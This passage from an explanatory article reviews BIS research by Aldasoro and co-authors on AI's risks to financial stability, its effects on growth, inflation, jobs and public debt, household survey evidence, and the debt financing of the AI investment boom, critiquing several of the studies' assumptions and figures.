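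The effect of interest rates shows how severe the scenario is. If yields went from 3% to 30%, a ten-year bond paying 3% a year would lose more than four-fifths of its value, and banks hold many such bonds. Aldasoro and his co-authors give no date or probability for the scenario and do not estimate the losses. They note that a slower transition, or policies that support incomes, would reduce the harm. They present the scenario as a reason to make contingency plans.

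### Which risks need rules?

For regulation, the authors draw eight principles from existing American, European, Chinese and international frameworks:

1. Benefit to society and the environment
2. Transparency
3. Accountability
4. Fairness
5. Protection of privacy
6. Safety and security
7. Human oversight
8. Robustness and reliability

To put them into practice, they suggest measures such as outside audits, gradual roll-outs, sharing incident reports and "war-gaming" AI failures. They want common international standards, because a firm could otherwise move its risky systems to the most lenient country.

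Aldasoro and his co-authors would regulate only risks that fall on people outside the firm, which economists call externalities. If a bank buys a poor chatbot and annoys its customers, it bears the cost and has every reason to fix the problem. If its trading agent sets off a crash, others bear the losses. The test is clear in these two cases but still covers many risks, since they count harm to competition, privacy and consumers as well as to financial stability. Their principles also do not settle which should take priority when two conflict. Transparency might rule out the most accurate credit model, for instance, and they say that methods for explaining such models lag behind.

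The paper calls financial stability "an important pillar of AI safety". Many AI systems that each work as intended can still endanger it if they all react to bad news in the same way. Discussions of AI safety often centre instead on what a single system might do.

### Could AI prevent a crisis?

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2023 that AI is poorly suited to macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system safe. They gave five reasons. Crises are rare, so there are few examples to learn from. Each is different, so the lessons of one may not fit the next. People change their behaviour when policy changes, which makes patterns found in old data less reliable (the Lucas critique). "Financial stability" is too vague a goal to give a machine. Even with a clearer goal, AI might pursue it in ways that society would reject. The last two reasons matter most if AI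 is seen as "a rational maximising agent", as Danielsson (2025) sees it in *AI and financial stability*, because such an agent needs something definite to maximise.

Aldasoro and colleagues accept these as problems for traditional machine learning but expect future systems to do better. Such systems could learn from individual transactions, news and simulated crises, and might find warning signs that different crises share. Better causal reasoning could help with the Lucas critique, and progress in alignment could help with the choice of goals. Their argument depends on advances that had not happened when they wrote it. Simulated crises may also be a poor substitute for real ones, because they contain only the dangers their designers thought of.

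Aldasoro has since helped to test AI on two narrower tasks. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (2025), he, Peter Hördahl, Andreas Schrimpf and Sonya Zhu built indicators of conditions in the US government bond, foreign exchange and money markets. They then forecast the range of possible outcomes, including extremely bad ones. Their best models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

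They scored the forecasts by quantile loss. Suppose a model forecasts that stress has a 90% chance of staying below q, and the actual level turns out to be y. The loss is 0.9·(y − q) if y is above q and 0.1·(q − y) if it is below, so underestimating stress produces nine times the loss of overestimating it by the same amount. Random forests cut this loss by up to 27% compared with models that use only an indicator's own past. The gains were clearest for forecasts three to twelve months ahead. The most useful predictors included tight funding, overextended investors and stress in the other markets.

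This answers part of Danielsson and Uthemann's case, because market stress is more common than a full crisis and so gives a model more data to learn from. But 27% is the best result, not the typical one, and a variable can be a useful predictor without being a cause. The Lucas critique also still applies, because investors would adjust if central banks began to act on such forecasts, and the old patterns could fade.

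The other test, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), is by Aldasoro and Ajit Desai of the Bank of Canada. During the day a bank must make large payments to other banks from a limited pool of cash. Paying at once may leave it with nothing for an urgent payment, but waiting holds up the other banks. Aldasoro and Desai described such situations, including sudden shortages and competing priorities, to a ChatGPT reasoning model and asked what the bank should do. Without special training, the model kept cash in reserve, put urgent payments first and balanced delay against the use of cash, much as a careful human manager would.

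The authors suggest that banks could automate routine cash management in this way, with safeguards. However, they tested the agent only in simple simulated scenarios, advising one bank at a time. Holding back cash is prudent for one bank, but if every bank used the same model and followed its advice to wait, each would be short of the payments the others were holding back.

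## What does he expect AI to do to growth, prices, jobs and debt?

Aldasoro's benign scenario for banks draws on a model of AI's economic effects he had already built with Doerr, Gambacorta and Rees. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), they expect AI to raise output a great deal in the long run. AI's effect on prices in the first few years depends on whether people anticipate the gains.

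### An index of what AI can do

The model needs a measure of how far AI can affect the work in each industry. Aldasoro and his co-authors built theirs on a 2021 study by Felten and colleagues, which links 10 AI applications, such as translation, to 52 abilities that jobs require. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Survey answers on whether an application is useful for an ability give each pair a score from 0 to 1.
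2. The ten scores for an ability add up to its exposure, from 0 to 10.
3. An occupation's exposure is the average over all 52 abilities, weighted by how much the job uses each.
4. An industry's exposure is the average over its occupations, weighted by employment.

Finance and insurance score among the highest for exposure to AI, and agriculture scores among the lowest because the least exposed jobs are mostly physical. A high score means only that AI can do something relevant to the work, which could make an accountant faster or replace them.

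### From productivity to output

In the model, households work, save and spend, and firms combine labour and capital with supplies from other industries. US input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, determine the strength of the links between industries. AI permanently raises total factor productivity (TFP), the output firms get from given amounts of labour and capital. The authors choose a total gain, divide it among industries according to the index and let it build up over ten years.

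The total is 1.5 percentage points a year and GDP ends up about 35% higher, according to Michaela Elfsbacka-Schmöller's *Discussion* (2024) of the paper at a central bank conference in Madrid that October. Ten years at 1.5% raise TFP by only 16%, so the model roughly doubles the initial gain. Investment explains much of this. In a textbook economy with a single industry, output is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

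where A is TFP, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. A higher A makes capital more profitable, so firms invest until K has grown as much as Y. Output then rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), or by 25% if α is one third. Supply links probably account for much of the remaining difference, because an industry gains again when its suppliers become more productive.

Elfsbacka-Schmöller called the 1.5 points an "ad-hoc" assumption and asked for simulations with other values. The objection matters because a gain of 0.5 points a year would, in the same proportions, raise output by only about 10%. The model may also count some of the benefit of extra capital twice. *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (2024), a policy brief by Aldasoro, Doerr, Gelos and colleagues, puts most published estimates at 0.5 to 1.5 points a year. Those estimates are for output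 per worker, which already includes the benefit of extra capital. If the model's 1.5 points come from this range, it treats them as TFP and then adds the capital again.

An industry's exposure to AI has little to do with how much it grows in the long run. Cheaper supplies and higher demand matter more. The industries whose output grows most also see the largest falls in prices and hours worked.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* also reports simulations in which AI raises productivity in only one sector. For the same overall gain in productivity, output grows twice as much when AI affects sectors that make consumption goods as when it affects those that make investment goods. The paper attributes the difference to supply links, since a consumer industry that expands also buys more from its suppliers. The result is surprising, because cheaper machines should help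 every industry that uses them. Elfsbacka-Schmöller sees it as a reason for policies that promote AI in consumer industries, but one model is limited evidence for that.

### Why prices could fall before they rise

If nobody expects the gains, supply at first grows faster than demand, because firms find each year that they can produce more at lower cost, while households spend more only as their incomes rise. Inflation falls and the central bank cuts its interest rate. Later, higher wages and investment let demand catch up. Inflation then rises moderately, and the central bank raises its rate above the starting level.

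If people do expect the gains, they start spending more at once because they know they will be richer. The economy cannot yet produce much more, so inflation rises immediately. The extra consumption also draws resources away from investment, so output grows more slowly at first. Output eventually reaches the same level whether or not people expect the gains.

In his brief with Gelos, Aldasoro considers the first case more likely, citing evidence from earlier general-purpose technologies. By contrast, Abo-Zaid (2026) estimates in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, and that its effect has grown recently.

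Both could be right, because Abo-Zaid's index of AI activity includes investment and data centres, which add to demand while companies are still building them. Aldasoro's model takes the productivity gain as given, and investment responds to it. The 2024 paper argued that AI would spread quickly because it "does not require the deployment of new hardware". That is true of a firm that subscribes to a chatbot, but the company that runs the chatbot needs a lot of hardware.

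Elfsbacka-Schmöller also questioned the interest rate results because the model only moves output to a higher level. A true general-purpose technology keeps improving and leads to other inventions, so it should raise the economy's growth rate. If growth were permanently faster, the interest rate that keeps inflation steady would also be permanently higher.

### Displaced workers and public debt

The model is less useful for judging whether AI will cause unemployment. Elfsbacka-Schmöller pointed out that it does not clearly distinguish workers whom AI makes more productive from workers whom AI replaces. If many workers lost their jobs for good, wages and spending would fall. A central bank might then struggle to raise inflation to its target, whereas in the model it later has to restrain inflation.

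Aldasoro and his co-authors wrote in the July 2024 brief that the more the new tasks differ from the old ones, the longer displaced workers take to find jobs, and that some may never work again. Displaced workers would spend less, which would strengthen AI's downward effect on inflation. The brief does not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* addresses the question with a different model, by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul. The model has two types of household, which spend different shares of any extra income, and it also covers the long-run interest rate. Elfsbacka-Schmöller had suggested adding both features to Aldasoro's model. The four scenarios range from business as usual to "transformative AI" and include a "demand bottleneck".

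On public debt, the brief reaches no firm conclusion. Faster growth brings in more tax, but it may also raise interest rates, and governments may have to support people who lose their jobs. A standard approximation shows why the first two effects can cancel out:

change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g)·d − s

Here d is debt as a share of GDP, r is the interest rate on it, g is the growth rate and s is the budget surplus before interest. If debt equals GDP, an extra point of growth lowers the ratio by about one point a year. If r also rises by a point, the benefit disappears as old debt comes due and the government refinances it at the new rate. The authors doubt that AI can fully offset the costs of ageing populations and the move to green energy.

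### What American households expected

The model's inflation result depends on expectations, so it helps to know what people expected. Aldasoro, Doerr and Gambacorta worked with Olivier Armantier of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Tommaso Oliviero of the University of Naples Federico II on questions for the New York Fed's consumer survey of February 2024. The results cover 893 people from a representative panel of US household heads. In *Survey evidence on gen AI and households*, Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024) report that "almost half" had used generative AI in the past year (about 44%, judging by the figures for men and women), but only 14% used it weekly.

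On average, respondents saw a 27 to 30% chance that AI would make them more productive or help them find new job opportunities, and a 13% chance of losing their job or some of their pay. Men, younger people and those with more education or income expected larger benefits, but all groups thought the risks were low. Few people were counting on large gains, which is closer to the case in which inflation falls first. The survey is only a rough guide to this, because the questions covered people's own jobs, not their future spending.

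Respondents trusted AI less than they trusted humans in every area, especially in banking, health and public policy. They trusted large technology companies least to keep their data safe. Most respondents wanted rules on the use of AI.

Half of the men but 37% of the women had used generative AI. Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues tested possible reasons for this difference in *The gen AI gender gap* (2024), using 890 of the responses. They first adjusted for demographic differences such as age, income and education, then added other factors one at a time.

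| What the estimate takes into account | Remaining gap in use, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 |
| Demographics | 10.4 |
| Demographics, plus perceived benefits and risks | 8.4 |
| Demographics, plus privacy and trust | 7.5 |
| Demographics, plus self-rated knowledge of AI | 0.5 |

These factors overlap, so the authors also divided up the gap using a method whose results do not depend on the order in which they add the factors. Knowledge accounts for 74% of the part that the three factors explain. Privacy and trust account for about half of the rest, and perceived benefits and risks for the other half.

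The 74% is weak evidence of what would happen if women received more training, because people also learn about AI by using it. The authors acknowledge that their findings are not necessarily causal. Some of their descriptions also fit the data poorly. They write that men worry less about privacy and see lower risks, but men and women gave nearly identical scores for fear of data breaches and data abuse, and men put their chance of losing their job to AI slightly higher (11% against 8%). Men and women differed more clearly in trust. Women were more reluctant to rely on AI instead of a human, most of all in medicine.

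Aldasoro and Doerr presented the model and the household survey in a BIS podcast on 10 May 2024. They discussed how widespread use of AI might affect inflation and the world economy, and how consumers see its effect on their lives.

### Early evidence from European firms

By 2026 there was enough data to look for the productivity gains in companies. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro and co-authors, including economists at the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, studied more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. They had to account for the possibility that well-run firms adopt AI earlier and also produce more per worker for other reasons.

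The authors therefore matched each European firm with comparable American ones and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would use AI. A European firm's good management cannot influence what its American peers do, so differences in predicted adoption should reflect how useful AI is for that kind of firm. The results would still be misleading if the kinds of firm more likely to adopt AI were becoming more productive for another reason, such as better software.

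They estimate that AI raises output per worker by 4% on average, and they find no reduction in employment in the short run. Firms that adopt AI also pay higher wages. Medium-sized and large firms gain most. Spending on software, data or staff training increases the benefit, so adopting AI takes more effort than the 2024 paper suggested. heise online's report on the study, *Economically significant*, notes that the gain is smaller than other scenarios had predicted.

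The results agree with the direction of the 2024 model, in which productivity, wages and investment all rise, but they give much less support for the size of the productivity gain it assumes. The model assumes a gain of about 16% across the economy after ten years, while the 4% applies only to firms that use AI. If 40% of firms used AI, for instance, and the others gained nothing, average productivity would rise by about 1.6%, roughly one year's worth of the assumed gain.

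The authors also attribute the 4% to capital deepening, or more capital per worker. TFP is the part of productivity growth that extra capital does not explain, so the study does not confirm the TFP gain that drives the model. Stable employment at the firms that adopt AI also does not rule out job losses at competitors that lose business to them.

### From cash flow to debt

Investment in AI was already large, though the gains were still small. According to *Financing the AI boom*, his January 2026 Bulletin with Doerr and Rees, US spending on data centres and IT factories reached 1% of GDP by mid-2025. Total IT investment reached 5% of GDP, above its dot-com peak in 2000. Data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over three years, though this may overstate their contribution because companies import some of the equipment.

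The leading investors, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, used to pay for expansion from their profits and had less debt than other firms. Aldasoro and his co-authors argue that the planned spending is now too large for that, citing the fact that these companies' free cash flow has fallen below their capital spending. But free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, so the comparison shows that investment takes more than half of their operating cash flow, not necessarily that it exceeds it. The argument that these companies will borrow more depends mainly on forecasts that annual spending on data centres will rise by $100 billion to $225 billion within five years.

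Selling new shares could raise the money too, but share prices are volatile and the sale would dilute existing owners' stakes. Debt spreads the cost over the life of a data centre. Private credit funds can adapt a loan to risks that deter banks and bond investors, such as a delayed power connection or dependence on a single tenant.

Private credit to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit. The category includes "big data" and cloud firms, so the amount for AI alone is smaller. Aldasoro and his co-authors project $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030, based on investment growth of 50% to 300%. Growth of 300% would raise the total from $200 billion to $800 billion, not $600 billion.

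AI loans account for about 5% of lending at the average fund, which the Bulletin calls modest. But only about a fifth of funds lend to AI companies. If the 5% average includes the funds that don't, AI loans make up roughly a quarter of lending at the funds that do.

### Do lenders and shareholders disagree?

The Bulletin's main concern is how AI companies' loans and shares are priced. Private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other borrowers. The funds seem to regard AI loans as ordinary risks, while share prices imply exceptional profits. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees conclude that either lenders underestimate the risks or shareholders overestimate future earnings.

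A third possibility is that neither lenders nor shareholders are wrong. A lender receives at most the interest and principal, whereas a shareholder also benefits from a small chance of enormous success, so a risky company can have a high share price and pay an ordinary rate on its loans. The borrowers in the private credit data may also be very different companies from the technology giants whose share prices have risen so much.

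According to the Bulletin, the risks to growth and financial stability "appear moderate", provided that AI companies meet high earnings expectations. The AI boom is about as large relative to GDP as the American shale boom of the 2010s and half as large as the dot-com boom. Japan's property boom and Australia's mining boom were more than five times larger than the AI boom. After past booms ended, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. A boom's size is an imperfect predictor of the slowdown, though, because the largest slowdown followed the relatively small dot-com boom.

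Aldasoro and his co-authors also warn in the Bulletin that hidden borrowing and a fall in share prices could make the damage worse than in past booms. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* emphasised this warning and portrayed them as doubting that the risks were only moderate.

### A graver warning from the BIS

Three other BIS economists, Eren, Krohn and Todorov, describe some of the hidden borrowing in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (March 2026). They use "shadow borrowing" to mean technology companies taking on obligations that work like debt but mostly stay off their balance sheets. Private credit funds and insurers put up much of the money. Banks provide credit lines to the vehicles that hold the assets, so trouble at one of these vehicles could reach the banks.

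The BIS's annual report that June was much more pessimistic than Aldasoro's Bulletin. It warned that a repricing of risk, whether from an AI bust or higher interest rates, could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis did, according to Zhang Yaqi's 2026 article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. According to Quartz (2026), the report also raised concerns about circular financing, in which chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI labs that then commit to buying their chips or computing power. The terms are often secret, and borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

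Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees compared the boom with past ones and measured how much private lenders had at stake, while the annual report considered how bad a sudden loss of confidence could be. In both assessments, the outcome depends on whether AI earns enough. But the Bulletin mentioned circular deals and off-balance-sheet debt only briefly and did not measure them, so its assessment of "moderate" is least reliable for the arrangements that most concerned the BIS in June.

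Other BIS economists gave further reasons for caution in July. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* reports on a study by Rungcharoenkitkul in which companies overinvest because they are competing for a few dominant positions, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. *AI disruption in private credit*, by Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, examines lending to software firms, whose revenue generative AI could threaten. Business development companies, a type of American investment fund, had made about a fifth of their loans to these firms, worth about $115 billion, but the loans showed no damage yet.

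*Financing the digital economy*, Aldasoro's September article with Abbassi and Doerr, describes digital businesses that private lenders had also financed. Private credit is therefore exposed to AI in two ways. Companies that borrowed to build data centres may be unable to repay if AI disappoints, and the software firms that private lenders financed earlier may lose customers to AI if it succeeds.

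In October, Eren (2026) reported in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of AI infrastructure. By then, the move to debt that Aldasoro and his co-authors had predicted in January was well under way.
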